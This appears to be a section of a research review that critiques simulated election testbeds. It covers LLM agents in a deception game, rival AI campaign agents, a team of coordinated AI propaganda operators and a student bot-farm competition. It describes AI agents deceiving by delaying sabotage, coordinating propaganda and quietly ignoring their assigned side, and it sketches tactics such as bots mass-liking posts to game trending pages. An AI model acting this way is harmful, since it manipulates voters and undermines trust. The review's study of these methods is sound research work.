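To measure reputation, Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice had 76, Diana 63, Charlie 49, Bob 42 and Eve 29. Over the remaining games, Alice and Diana got onto approved teams 46% more often than Bob and Eve (150 times against 103). The difference was still 38% when Ellawela excluded leaders picking themselves.

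This is a correlation, and memory may not be the cause. All five agents were the same model with the same instructions, so they had no lasting differences in character to discover. The praise they received depended heavily on their roles. The others called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. A player who happened to draw good roles early would therefore collect more praise, even though the game draws roles afresh each time and earlier roles don't predict later ones. Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". Leaders may also have preferred certain names for reasons unrelated to the notes.

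Running the same series without notes would help to separate these explanations. Ellawela ran 60 games without memory and 60 matching games with it, in groups of five to ten, but reports who won and not who got onto the teams. The evil side won 48 games without memory and 40 with it. Memory may have helped the good players, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if memory made no difference.

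Ellawela also found that evil players at medium or high reasoning effort let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in 9 of 12 games (75%), compared with 36% of games at low effort. The groups are small, but a campaign agent could use the same tactic by posting accurately for weeks before publishing a single smear. A simulated campaign would have to last longer than a day to detect this.

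*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) handles memory more cleanly. Its 20 agents announce whom they intend to attack, or that they will attack nobody, and then act. In some runs, each agent sees a summary of how often each neighbour's actions matched its announcements. Because the program keeps this record, researchers know that it is accurate and can switch it off, whereas a diary written by an LLM may leave things out or get them wrong. But a score doesn't show why an agent lost trust. The agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) pass on their judgements of each other in free text, which can include the reasons. A campaign testbed could use a program's record to check what candidates did and gossip to spread accusations.

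### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how much a scandal hurts a candidate or a rival who made it up. Measuring both effects requires four versions of the same campaign. In each version, voters can look up how Brandt voted on the Eastside clinic, and an anonymous account posts the accusation, so nobody knows at first whom to blame.

| Version | Day 4 | What the council's record shows | Day 6 |
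|---|---|---|---|
| No scandal | Neutral post about Brandt | Brandt voted to keep the clinic open | Neutral news item |
| True scandal | Post accusing Brandt of voting to close the clinic | Brandt voted to close it | Neutral news item |
| False scandal | The same post | Brandt voted to keep it open | Neutral news item |
| False scandal traced to the rival | The same post | Brandt voted to keep it open | News item proving that Adler's staff made up the accusation |

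Voters need to be able to consult the council's record. Without it, the true and false versions would look identical to them, and any difference between the results would be noise. Voters might also consult the record when there is no scandal, so a careful designer would run the first version with each of the two records.

Comparing the false scandal with no scandal measures how much a smear damages Brandt. Comparing the false scandal with the true one shows whether checking protects an innocent candidate. The last version shows what Adler loses by being caught, but its news item also clears Brandt. A fifth version, in which the news reports that the accusation is false without saying who made it up, would separate the two effects.

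Everything else has to stay fixed. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* tests messages about turnout while keeping the voters' profiles, the network and the feed's ranking rule the same in every condition. In the days before the election, it records how likely each agent is to vote, and then it records the final decision. A scandal experiment should likewise ask about trust in both candidates every day, because damage that fades by election day would not appear in the vote. The scandal should target Brandt regardless of who is ahead, and the candidates should swap names and policies in half the runs.

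Having Adler make a new, true claim on day 8, for example about bus fares, in the same words in every version would test whether lost trust weakens later messages. If fewer voters believe the claim after the exposure, the scandal has reduced Adler's influence as well as popularity. Repeating the traced version with the voters' diaries and the old posts removed after day 6 would show whether the loss of influence depends on memory.

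The experiment needs far more than 11 runs. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that LLM agents' answers vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting Bao used, which is meant to remove randomness. If Brandt's share of the vote has a standard deviation of 10 points between otherwise identical runs, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect would require about 63 runs of each version, or 252 for all four.

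## Running rival AI campaigns against a no-campaign baseline

In the scandal experiment, the researcher decides in advance who posts what. When AI systems run both campaigns, they write their own messages and answer each other, so a researcher can also study strategy, such as whether to spend a budget early or late. But the cause of a change in opinion is harder to identify, because voters may change their views even without a campaign, and the campaigners may not argue what the researcher told them to.

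### A game that penalises strong messages

*Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation* (Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim, 2025) simulates a contest between two LLM campaign agents over false claims, such as that the Earth is flat. The red agent spreads the claim and the blue agent debunks it. They take turns broadcasting messages to 50 artificial voters, each represented only by a number from −1 (rejects the claim) to 1 (accepts it). The voters also influence one another under a bounded-confidence rule, responding only to opinions near their own. Blue starts with 20 voters (those below −0.5), red starts with 10 (those above 0.5), and the other 20 are neutral.

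An LLM judge gives each message a potency score, which determines how far it can move voters. Each blue message uses up part of a budget of 100, in proportion to its potency. Red has no budget, but voters tend to reject its most potent messages. *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents* (Nasim, Gilani and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion simulator in which this rejection mainly affects messages to voters firmly on blue's side, to imitate people's scepticism towards blatant misinformation. Neither paper gives a formula for the rejection or for the deduction from blue's budget.

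These penalties are not backlash. A rejected message fails to persuade, but the published rules don't make voters trust red less next time, and blue loses only resources.

Qasmi and colleagues tested heavy early use of resources by multiplying the potency of blue's messages by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1, for the first 20 rounds. Blue's share of the voters peaked at 52%, but the strategy used up its resources so quickly that the researchers limited these runs to 50 rounds. If, for example, a message of full potency used 10 units (an invented figure), ten such messages would exhaust the budget by round 20. In a 100-round game, blue would then have to stay silent for its other 40 turns while red continued.

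That is a good reason to expect the early gain to fade, but the experiment barely tests it. The runs ended too early to show what would happen over 100 rounds. Blue also reached about 50% in the ordinary 100-round runs with the same threshold, and the extra 2 points are just one voter in a population of 50. The experiment also lacks a no-campaign baseline.

Blue's lead over red is even less informative. Blue started with twice as many voters and had a higher base potency (0.6 against 0.5). The judge's criteria also favoured a debunker, since they included credible evidence and whether a message "effectively address[es] the misinformation". Two judges who scored the same messages often disagreed, with Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance) ranging from 0.035 to 0.59 across nine set-ups. Because potency moves the voters, the judges' errors directly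 affect the result.

The printed update rule also has a reversed sign. With a threshold of 0.7, a voter at 0.4 whose neighbour is at 0.2 would move away from the neighbour, to 0.54, whereas the usual rule would move the voter to 0.26. The program may contain the same error, because polarisation was much higher with wide thresholds than with narrow ones, and wide thresholds normally lead to agreement. But the reversed sign may be only a misprint, and two campaigns pulling in opposite directions could also explain the polarisation. Anyone who reuses the model should first check by hand how two voters' opinions change when they meet.

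### Replacing the numbers with voters who read

Nasim and Fay kept the contest but used LLM voters and gave both campaigns the same budget. Each of their 30 voters has a persona with an age band, occupation, location, news habit and writing style, but no political views. In a pilot, voters who chose their own opening opinions all hedged and scored 0, so Nasim and Fay assigned the starting attitudes, with more voters rejecting the claim than accepting it.

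In each round, a voter reads the current opinions of four others and any campaign message addressed to it, then rewrites its own opinion in at most 80 tokens (roughly 60 words). The voter's starting opinion also goes into each revision as an anchor. One campaign agent (the proponent) argues for a claim, and another (the challenger) argues against it. Each side has a budget of 250 deliveries over 25 rounds, and each delivery sends one message to one randomly chosen voter, so the average voter receives about eight messages from each side. Eight rounds without campaign messages follow, to test whether any effect lasts.

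After the run ends, a separate model scores the written opinions from −1 to 1. Voters and campaigners never see these scores, so, unlike the judge's potency scores in the earlier game, they cannot influence the election.

Nasim and Fay tested each of eight claims with no campaign, only a proponent campaign, only a challenger campaign, and both. The single-campaign runs are necessary because two effective campaigns can cancel out, and a researcher who saw only the combined result might conclude that neither worked. For the claim that social media is a principal cause of the recent rise in teenagers' mental-health problems, each campaign alone moved average opinion by about 0.05 in its own direction, but the two together barely moved it. These comparisons took 544 of the 992 runs. Another 320 tested what happens when the voters form two communities, and the remaining 128 tested the timing of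 spending.

### Opinions that move without a campaign

Voters started with the same spread of attitudes on all eight claims, but even with no campaign they drifted towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. Average opinion fell by 0.15 on the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, and rose by 0.15 on the claim that vaccination has substantially reduced child mortality. Voters moved least on the three contested claims, drifting slightly towards rejection.

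The LLM playing the voters presumably learned in training which claims are true, and that knowledge can influence a voter's opinion each time the voter rewrites it. A drift of 0.15 is large for this simulation, equal to the biggest campaign effect that Nasim and Fay report for their main timing experiment.

Opinions also became more alike without any campaign. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, fell by 29 to 45%. Variance can fall even when the average opinion doesn't drift. For example, if half the voters move from −0.5 to −0.4 and the other half from 0.5 to 0.4, the average stays at 0 while the variance falls by 36%, from 0.25 to 0.16. Across the eight claims, the size of the drift was almost unrelated to the loss of variance (a correlation of 0.17).

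Campaigns reduced the variance further on every claim. Qasmi and colleagues also measured polarisation by variance but saw it rise. Whether rival campaigns appear to polarise a population can therefore depend on how the designer has voters update their opinions. The convergence may not carry over to people, since groups of LLM agents tend to agree more than human groups do.

### Campaigners who argue for the other side

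Even after Nasim and Fay subtracted the drift, the effects depended more on whether the claim was true than on which side the campaigner was assigned. On the three false claims, no campaign left acceptance above the baseline, including the one meant to promote the claim. On the two well-supported claims, the challenger's campaign *raised* acceptance, by 0.08 for nuclear power's safety and 0.21 for vaccination.

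To find out why, Nasim and Fay had a model classify every campaign message by the position it actually argued, without telling the model which side had written it. On four claims, the campaigner with the weaker case often failed to argue for its own side.

| Claim | Campaigner | What its messages argued |
|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | Proponent | 97% argued that the claim is false |
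| 5G networks harm health | Proponent | 7% supported the claim and 55% hedged |
| Nuclear power is the safest large-scale source of electricity | Challenger | 22% supported the claim |
| Vaccination has substantially reduced child mortality | Challenger | 58% supported the claim |

The MMR proponent typically opened with "I will not argue that MMR causes autism" and then debunked the claim. The artificial voters therefore saw hardly any vaccine misinformation, but someone who trusted the labels might conclude that they are immune to it.

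Genetically modified food is a better test of whether the voters themselves resist false claims. Nasim and Fay class the claim that approved products pose distinctive health risks as mostly false, and both campaigners argued their own side in at least 76% of messages about it. The proponent gained some ground by about round 4 but lost it in the quiet rounds, whereas the challenger's effect lasted. Nasim and Fay describe this reversal in their appendix, but they write in the main text that the quiet rounds did not return the effect towards zero on any topic.

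The same problem could ruin a simulated election. If Adler's campaign agent quietly declines to attack Brandt, attacks will look harmless. If only Adler's agent declines to attack, the simulation will favour Brandt for reasons unrelated to the voters. Deleting the messages that didn't follow instructions does not help, because voters have already read them and passed on their reactions. A researcher can instead choose claims that the model will argue from both sides, as Nasim and Fay did for their timing experiment. On their claim, one side followed its instructions in 76% of messages and the other in all of them. The remaining messages hedged but did not switch sides.

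### When to spend the budget

The timing experiment used the claim that economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions, because opinions on it drifted least. Each campaign made its 250 deliveries early (rounds 1–9), late (rounds 17–25) or throughout. An early or late campaign reached about 28 of the 30 voters in each active round, while one that ran throughout reached 10.

The payoff is average opinion after the quiet rounds minus average opinion in the matched run with no campaign. The proponent wants it to be high and the challenger wants it to be low. These are the payoffs when each side spends either early or late:

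| | Challenger early | Challenger late |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent early | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| Proponent late | about +0.09 | +0.03 |

The +0.09 is calculated from other published figures. Nasim and Fay report that the payoff averaged 0.076 higher when the schedules differed than when they matched. The two matching payoffs average 0.045, so the other two must average 0.121. One of those is 0.15, so the other is about 0.09.

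A campaign's best reply is the schedule that serves it best against a given rival schedule. Suppose both sides start by spending early, which gives a payoff of +0.06. The proponent's best reply is to switch to late spending, which raises the payoff to +0.09. The challenger then does better by also spending late, which cuts it to +0.03. The proponent's best reply is now to return to early spending, which raises it to +0.15. The challenger then switches back to early spending too, and both sides are where they began.

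A pure-strategy equilibrium is a pair of schedules where neither side can gain by changing its own schedule alone. This table has none, because the proponent always wants to avoid the challenger's schedule and the challenger always wants to match the proponent's. Spending throughout was never the best reply for either side, and a proponent who spent late against a challenger who spent throughout got +0.13.

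The campaigns could still choose at random. With the four payoffs in the table, the proponent would do best to spend early about 40% of the time and the challenger about 80%, for an average payoff of roughly +0.08. These percentages are only illustrative, since small changes in the payoffs would change them considerably.

The payoffs are quite uncertain. Most are based on eight runs and have 95% confidence intervals of ±0.03 to ±0.10, while many of the differences that matter are smaller than 0.10. When Nasim and Fay repeatedly resampled their runs at random, 81% of the resulting tables had no pure-strategy equilibrium. Across all nine combinations, the proponent's average advantage from not matching the challenger was 0.042, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.072.

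Repeating the early and late schedules in other settings produced the same cycle. The gap between differing and matching schedules was 0.071 in a town divided into two opposed communities and 0.092 on the vaccination claim, and neither interval included zero. The vaccination result is weaker support than it looks because the challenger often argued for the claim, and two campaigns pushing in the same direction may achieve more by taking turns than by making similar points at once.

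Nasim and Fay also replayed the same deliveries to voters represented only by numbers, with the same networks and starting attitudes. Late spending by both sides was the only pure-strategy equilibrium, and it appeared in every resample at the end of the campaign. Each message pushed a neutral voter by 0.1, and every round pulled voters 30% of the way back towards their starting opinion. If neighbours had no effect, only about 0.3% (0.7¹⁶) of a push would remain after 16 rounds, so the effect of early messages had almost vanished by the end. The equilibrium stayed the same when the researchers removed this pull, so fading cannot be the whole explanation.

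A researcher using the numerical voters would advise both campaigns to save their money for the end, but no fixed schedule is safe with the LLM voters. The deliveries were identical, so the difference must come from how the voters respond to them. Nobody has shown which population, if either, responds to timing as people do.

### A team of AI operators

Each campaign so far has been a single agent. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Southern California (USC) and the University of Naples, gave one campaign a team of ten AI operators. They promoted a candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary agents on an imitation of X. The candidate was fictitious, according to USC's own article, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026). Half the ordinary agents shared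 the campaign's politics, half opposed them, and there was no rival campaign.

The researchers compared three conditions, with ten runs of 50 steps each. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held a private strategy session every five steps as well. In these sessions, each operator reviewed the team's results and made three recommendations, and another agent compiled the five most popular into a plan.

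| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Share of possible links between operators that existed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
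| Average number of posts in a chain started by an operator | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as planning together. This is true of who interacted with whom, but less true of what the operators posted and shared. Knowing their teammates produced only a fifth of the total rise in the similarity of their posts and three eighths of the rise in overlapping re-shares.

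Much of the coordination also appeared in the goal-only condition, where the operators knew nothing about each other. In that condition, 83% of re-shares went to teammates, compared with the 18% expected if operators had chosen at random among the other 49 accounts. Ten agents told to promote the same candidate will tend to like the same posts.

The second condition doesn't test the effect of knowing one's teammates alone, either. The prompt listed the teammates' names, but it also told the operators that they "must actively coordinate" and that "Coordination is not optional". Ballon describes the condition as "simply telling the bots who their teammates were", and the paper makes the same claim. To support it, the researchers would need another condition that gave the operators the names without ordering them to coordinate.

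The hashtag is a clever measure because only the operators know it at the start, so its no-campaign baseline is zero. It appeared in 42% of original posts in the first condition, 47% in the second and 54% in the third, and ordinary agents who already shared the campaign's politics adopted it faster. But those percentages include the operators' own posts. They are also identical to those in the preprint, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), which had only three runs per condition. The published version attributes them to ten runs, although most of its other results changed.

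None of these measures shows whether anyone came to support the candidate. An agent can use a hashtag to argue against it, and the researchers did not ask the ordinary agents about their opinions or votes. Adding a vote and a run without the operators would make the study a test of persuasion, and adding a second team of operators would make it a contest between rival campaigns.

The researchers also ran a larger simulation, with 100 operators and 400 ordinary agents, over 300 steps. Each agent had a 4% chance of acting at each step, or about 12 actions over the run. Coordination was again lowest when operators knew only their goal. The overlap in their re-shares was 0.28 in that condition, 0.32 when they knew their teammates and 0.40 with strategy sessions, while chains of posts grew from 2.22 to 2.67 and 2.71. This suggests that the pattern does not depend on a tiny network. But the larger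 simulation appears to have run only once per condition, and operators still made up a fifth of the population, which Orlando and colleagues acknowledge is more than in real influence operations. All the main runs used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the platform had no moderators to remove the operators.

### Checks to demand of a result

Before relying on a simulated contest between campaigns, a reader should look for evidence on each of these points.

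| Check | Qasmi and colleagues | Nasim and Fay | Orlando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline | None reported | Same network, personas and starting attitudes | None, but ordinary agents start without the hashtag |
| Adherence to the assigned side | Not reported | Every message classified | Not reported |
| Repeated runs | Number not stated | 8 to 20 per condition | 10 per condition in the main experiment |
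| Second scoring model | Two judges with weak to moderate agreement | 320 opinions scored again | None reported |
| Diversity of opinion | Variance | Variance, including within and between communities | Opinions not measured |

Comparisons with the baseline should show the raw change and the drift as well as the difference between them. Olejnik and colleagues call this difference "directional lift" and count movement towards the campaign's target as positive, even when the target is lower trust. From a lift of 0.3 alone, readers can't tell whether the campaign moved opinion by 0.3 or prevented a fall of 0.3.

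Researchers need to report adherence separately for each campaigner and each claim, since an overall average would have hidden the MMR proponent's result. They also need to check the classifier. Nasim and Fay put two sentences with known positions into every batch of messages and discarded the batch if the classifier assigned either one the opposite position.

As in ElecTwit, the number of runs matters more than the number of voters or posts. Eight runs with 30 voters each give a researcher eight observations, not 240. Orlando and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for overlapping re-shares by comparing every pair of operators. Ten operators make 45 pairs, or 450 over ten runs, but pairs from the same run share the same feed and history. Comparing the ten run averages would be a more cautious test.

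A second scoring model can reveal errors that repetition will not. Nasim and Fay scored opinions with Claude Haiku 4.5, then had the larger Claude Sonnet 5 score 320 of them again. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.93, and the models disagreed about which side a voter was on in only four cases. Sonnet's scores were 0.04 higher on average, a difference larger than the payoff when both campaigns spent late. Subtracting the baseline removes a constant error of that size, but not one that occurs only when a campaign is present. The models also come from the same family, and Sonnet wrote the campaign messages, so they may make the same errors. Human scoring would be a stronger check, which Nasim and Fay leave to future work.

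Measuring diversity of opinion takes more than a single figure for the whole population. Nasim and Fay divided some of their towns into two communities, one almost entirely opposed to the claim and the other mixed. Campaigns brought the communities' averages closer together but left nearly as much disagreement inside each one as before. On the emissions claim, dividing the towns also reduced the challenger's effect from −0.087 to −0.032. Voters in the hostile community already agreed with the challenger and had little room to move, while those in the mixed community barely responded. The proponent, by contrast, raised acceptance in the hostile community by about 0.25.

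## Letting people play the manipulators

LLMs running the campaigns try whatever tactics their prompts and training suggest, and some quietly fail to argue for their own side. People who want to win invent tactics the designer never thought of, drop the ones that fail, and look for whatever earns points. A testbed with human players can therefore show how well a platform withstands people who are trying to exploit it.

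Researchers have less control over human players than over artificial campaigners. They can restart the artificial ones from the same point as often as necessary, but students who have played an election once know how it works. Students also copy each other, form alliances and drop out. Teams choose their own tactics, so a tactic may win because the team that picked it is skilled.

### An election with 108 teams

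The University of New South Wales (UNSW) ran Capture the Narrative from 19 September to 17 October 2025. Vassar and colleagues report 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities. Mackey-Laws (2025), in *Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect*, reports "more than 75", which may be the number that stayed active.

The teams campaigned in a presidential election in Kingston, an invented island nation. Victor Hawthorne led the left-leaning People's Alliance, and Marina Castillo led the right-leaning Democratic-Republicans. The organisers assigned teams alternately to the two campaigns, so each side had about the same number. Each team could run one account by hand and up to 40 bots on Legit Social, an imitation of X with a trending page. The bots looked like ordinary members of the public to other users. They could post, reply, like, repost and follow, but not vote.

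The simulation had 4,000 artificial citizens, each with a profile of 40 attributes, including age, job, income, opinions and initial party leaning. The program moved them between activities such as browsing the feed, writing posts and reading the news. After each interaction, a partly random rule determined whether their opinions or choice of candidate changed. Vassar and colleagues don't give the formula, so outsiders can't work out how easy the citizens were to persuade.

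Seven other AI characters had special roles: two journalists, two columnists, the two candidates and the outgoing president. The journalists and columnists wrote for two simulated news sites, partly about what they saw on Legit Social, so a bot's post could also reach citizens through the news. Few simulations allow this, and it gives players a reason to write for reporters as well as voters.

The bots produced 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the platform. That is roughly 65,000 per team and 1,767 per citizen. If every team ran all 40 bots throughout, each bot posted about 58 times a day. No citizen could have read more than a tiny fraction of these posts, so each team's main problem was getting its posts seen.

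### What earned points

Teams had two scores, shown on a public leaderboard. The story score was meant to measure influence on the citizens, and the engagement score measured popularity on the platform. Most sources of points also rewarded something the organisers did not want.

| Source of points | Score | What else it rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen changes an opinion or choice of candidate after reading a team's posts | Story | Posting so much that most citizens have read something by the team |
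| The team's candidate leads a weekly poll | Story | Belonging to the stronger side |
| A journalist or columnist quotes a post | Story | Attracting attention, whether or not it wins votes |
| Likes and reposts | Engagement | Having the team's own bots like the post |
| A place on the homepage | Engagement | Getting those likes quickly |

When a citizen's opinion changed, the program credited every team whose posts that citizen had read since its previous update. If a citizen read twelve posts by team A and one by team B and then switched to Hawthorne, both teams got credit, even if an argument with a neighbour caused the switch. Vassar and colleagues don't explain whether team A got more credit than team B, or whether a team campaigning for Castillo would also have gained from a switch to Hawthorne.

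This rule favours teams that post a lot, even if their posts persuade nobody. Suppose a citizen reads 20 posts between updates, drawn at random from the platform, and a team wrote a fraction *f* of all posts. The chance that the citizen has read at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *f*)²⁰

A team with 1% of the posts would get credit for 18% of all changes of opinion, and a team with 5% would get credit for 64%. Vassar and colleagues blame the engagement score for rewarding volume, but the story score probably rewarded it too.

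It also gave more weight to changes close to election day. That makes sense for a campaign that only needs votes on one day, but it rewards a brief last-minute change more than a change of mind that has lasted three weeks.

### How the teams played

Before the contest, 59 students reported having a plan, and 42 described theirs. Some planned to create a trustworthy news outlet or a moderate-sounding persona and introduce political content gradually. Others planned to flood hashtags or to invent extremists who would make the other side look unreasonable.

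Afterwards, 44 students described what they had done. Seven had switched to spamming, giving up on "cohesive and subtle influence" once they saw that the scoring favoured quantity. Eight described dividing their bots into roles, such as "attractors" that posted and "boosters" that promoted the posts. Hammond Pearce, who led the competition, describes a team whose 40 bots worked this way. One bot posted and the other 39 liked the post within minutes, which was enough to put it at the top of the trending page.

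The paper's abstract goes further and claims that most teams put high-volume posting ahead of subtle influence. The seven million posts make that plausible, but seven descriptions out of 44 don't establish it. The contest also can't prove that the scoring caused the spamming, because every team was judged by the same two scores. The organisers could test this by dividing 108 teams among 18 copies of Kingston, six to a copy, and using a different score in half of the copies, which would also give them 18 election results instead of one.

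Some of the other tactics would be hard to get by prompting a model. According to Mackey-Laws, teams posted while their rivals were offline, and some set up shared servers to promote one another's content. Others sent citizens so many messages that rival teams' posts got lost. Some teams claimed to identify artificial citizens with up to 85% accuracy, which let them stop wasting messages on other bots. The winners, four master's students from Queensland University of Technology, looked for undecided citizens and sent them a mix of positive and negative messages.

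Mackey-Laws also reports that negativity worked better than praise, but the evidence is that outrage got more engagement. The organisers' article *Capturing the narrative* (Open Forum, 2026) quotes one finalist as saying, "We needed to get a bit more toxic to get engagement." A citizen who angrily replies to an attack on Castillo hasn't necessarily stopped supporting her. The organisers may be able to check whether such attacks changed citizens' support, because the program tracked which teams' posts a citizen had read before changing its mind. Backlash would be much harder to measure because the attackers posed as ordinary users.

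### The swing of 1.78 points

Hawthorne won by what the organisers call a very marginal amount. When they reran the simulation without any of the teams' content, Castillo won. UNSW's *Training the next generation to spot AI misinformation* (2025) puts the change in the vote at 1.7%, the organisers' own article gives 1.78%, and the competition paper gives no figure. If all 4,000 citizens voted, a 1.78% change would mean that 71 of them chose a different candidate (71 ÷ 4,000 = 1.775%).

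The organisers made the right kind of comparison, because a rerun without the bots is a no-campaign baseline. But they describe only one rerun, and the citizens' decisions involve chance. In the simplest case, where each citizen's vote is an independent coin toss, a candidate's share would have a standard deviation of 0.79 points, and the difference in that share between two identical elections would have a standard deviation of 1.12 points. A gap of at least 1.78 points would then occur by chance about one time in nine.

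Real variation could be smaller or larger than that. Many citizens presumably had firm preferences, which would make the result steadier. But they all read the same two news sites and influenced each other, so one story that happened to catch on could move hundreds of votes together. If the share had a standard deviation of 2 points across identical runs, two runs would differ by at least 1.78 points about half the time. The organisers could settle this by running the election several times with the recorded bot posts and several times without them. With a standard deviation of 1 point, ten runs of each would measure the effect to within about 0.9 points.

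The 1.78 points are the net advantage of Hawthorne's teams over Castillo's. About half the teams worked for Castillo, so the two sides' efforts may largely have cancelled out, and even a more precise figure would not show how much power the bots had. To estimate what one side achieved, the organisers would have to remove only that side's posts. That estimate would still be flawed, because the other teams' recorded replies would include answers to posts that no longer exist, whereas real players would have changed their tactics.

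The rerun also removed about 60% of the content, so citizens must have read more posts by other citizens or fewer posts altogether. Either change could shift votes without any persuasion by bots. A run in which bots post just as often, but about the weather, would help separate the effect of what they wrote from the effect of crowding the feed.

The organisers draw conclusions that are much too strong for this evidence. UNSW quotes Pearce as saying that the campaigns affected the simulated world "just as real-world bot campaigns impact the real-world too". Pearce also suggests that a year of such work by a government would do far more than four weeks of it by students. That may be true, but the contest didn't test whether the effect grows with time. A real influence campaign is also unlikely to write most of what appears on a large platform. Nor does the change of winner by itself show a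 large effect, since one vote can decide a close enough election.

### What playing did to the players

Capture the Narrative was also meant to teach. It follows inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weak dose of manipulation helps people resist a stronger one later. Vassar and colleagues surveyed 256 students before the contest and 83 after it, and compared the answers of those who took both surveys.

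The students did not become more confident that they could spot bots. Their median answer was 3 on a five-point scale both before and after the contest. They were also no more concerned about bots than before, and did not think them any more common or influential. With at most 83 pairs of answers, the survey could easily have missed a change smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Confidence is also a poor measure of skill. If bots are hard to recognise, a student who has built 40 of them may have good reason to be unsure. A better test would show students a set of posts before and after the contest and count how many they classify correctly.

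The clearest change was in how students felt about deliberately spreading misinformation. Before the contest, they mostly agreed that it would make them feel guilt, regret, shame and anxiety, and that they would want to correct it (medians of 1 or 2, where 1 means "strongly agree"). Afterwards, the medians were 3 or 4, meaning neutral or disagree, and all these changes were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Their stated views on whether they would spread misinformation for an employer hardly changed.

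Vassar and colleagues suggest that a competition without real victims can wear down people's reluctance to manipulate others, a serious possibility for anyone planning a similar event. But there was no comparison group, and the students may have understood the question differently the second time. After four weeks of lying to software, they may have read "I would feel guilty" with the game in mind. Asking about a specific real situation, such as a false story about a local candidate, would reduce the ambiguity. Two thirds of the original respondents did not complete the second survey. This doesn't explain the change, because the comparison includes only people who answered both surveys, but it is unclear how typical those people were.

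Of the 69 students who answered, 40% thought they could tell the organisers' artificial citizens from rival teams' bots, 32% were neutral and 27%, about 19 students, reported difficulty. Vassar and colleagues write that 59% of respondents were unable to distinguish them, but that figure wrongly counts the neutral answers as reports of difficulty.

The students were also comparing one kind of AI account with another, so their answers are not evidence for UNSW's broader claim that bots are becoming indistinguishable from humans.

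### Games for one player

Older games based on inoculation theory have a single player and a fixed script. In Bad News, from the University of Cambridge, the player builds a fake news empire and learns six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Harmony Square takes about ten minutes and deals with political misinformation, including bots and fake likes used to make a message look popular.

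A script makes these games much easier to evaluate, because researchers can randomly assign some people to play and others not to, and every player gets the same lesson. *Efficacy of Educational Misinformation Games* (Shi, 2023) summarises a randomised trial of Harmony Square. Compared with the control group, players found misinformation less reliable, were less likely to say they would share it and felt more confident in their judgements.

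Those results don't show whether players became better at telling true posts from false ones, and extra confidence is welcome only if they did. Suppose people rate true posts 5 out of 7 for reliability and false posts 3 before playing, then 4 and 2 afterwards. Both ratings have fallen by a point, so the players are more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. In an election, that could make them reject a true report about a candidate. A trial needs to include true posts, and its main result should be the change in the gap between the two ratings.

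Two other criticisms are about what the games leave out, so they don't contradict the trial. Duarte Lara (2021) argues that the games concentrate on psychological inoculation and ignore what manipulators are trying to achieve, and proposes a game that would teach policymakers to think like an adversary. Vassar and colleagues object that scripted content can't keep up with campaigns run by generative AI. Scripted games can teach players to recognise known tricks, but designers can't use them to learn new tricks from players.

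Shi built a game to fill the gap on AI. The player first helps Perry, a city council candidate, by targeting two voters with emotional advertisements. Then deepfakes of Perry begin to spread. Holding a press conference barely helps, the social media company charges a very high fee to remove the videos, and the player's government contacts have no law they can apply. The game then offers a cheap alternative, using AI bots to post realistic stories against the opponent.

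The smear campaign destroys the opponent's credibility and Perry wins. But voters are worn out and no longer know what to believe, so the maximum support any campaign can reach has fallen. Further attempts to manipulate them also fail.

Shi wrote this ending into the game, so it is not a finding about smear campaigns. Despite the paper's title, Shi tested the game only for usability, with about a dozen people, and did not measure whether they learned anything. The ending is still a useful idea for a testbed. Neither of Capture the Narrative's scores would have measured this kind of damage, but a designer could do so by letting citizens abstain and by checking whether they still believe a true announcement from a neutral source after the campaign.

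### When the result is the players' opinion

*Stress-Testing AI Threats to Elections*, by Mathews, Sawyer and colleagues, describes a University of British Columbia tabletop exercise in which people talked through an election without any human or simulated voters. The exercise had two sessions, both at a conference in Vancouver on 10 September 2025. The participants, academics and practitioners, joined groups representing government, civil society, academia, technology companies or "nefarious influencers". The election was set in the fictional country of Cascadia, whose election authority had just gained the power to order disinformation removed from the internet.

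The organisers introduced two complications. First, insulting deepfakes of the candidates, some of them sexual, appeared online, but hardly anyone had seen them yet. Later, close to polling day, an anti-government streamer urged followers to use AI to produce claims that the ballot-counting machines were faulty. Participants in both sessions judged the second threat greater because of its timing and because it attacked trust in the voting process.

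Participants also noticed risks in the responses. The academics debated whether publicising harmful content would spread it further, and others discussed the harm that removal orders could do. A simulated campaign would miss these problems unless its designer thought to include them. Scientific American's *When a Journalist Becomes a Disinformation Agent* describes a similar earlier exercise, in which about 70 journalists, students and others formed mock newsrooms and dealt with a stream of false reports about the 2020 US election.

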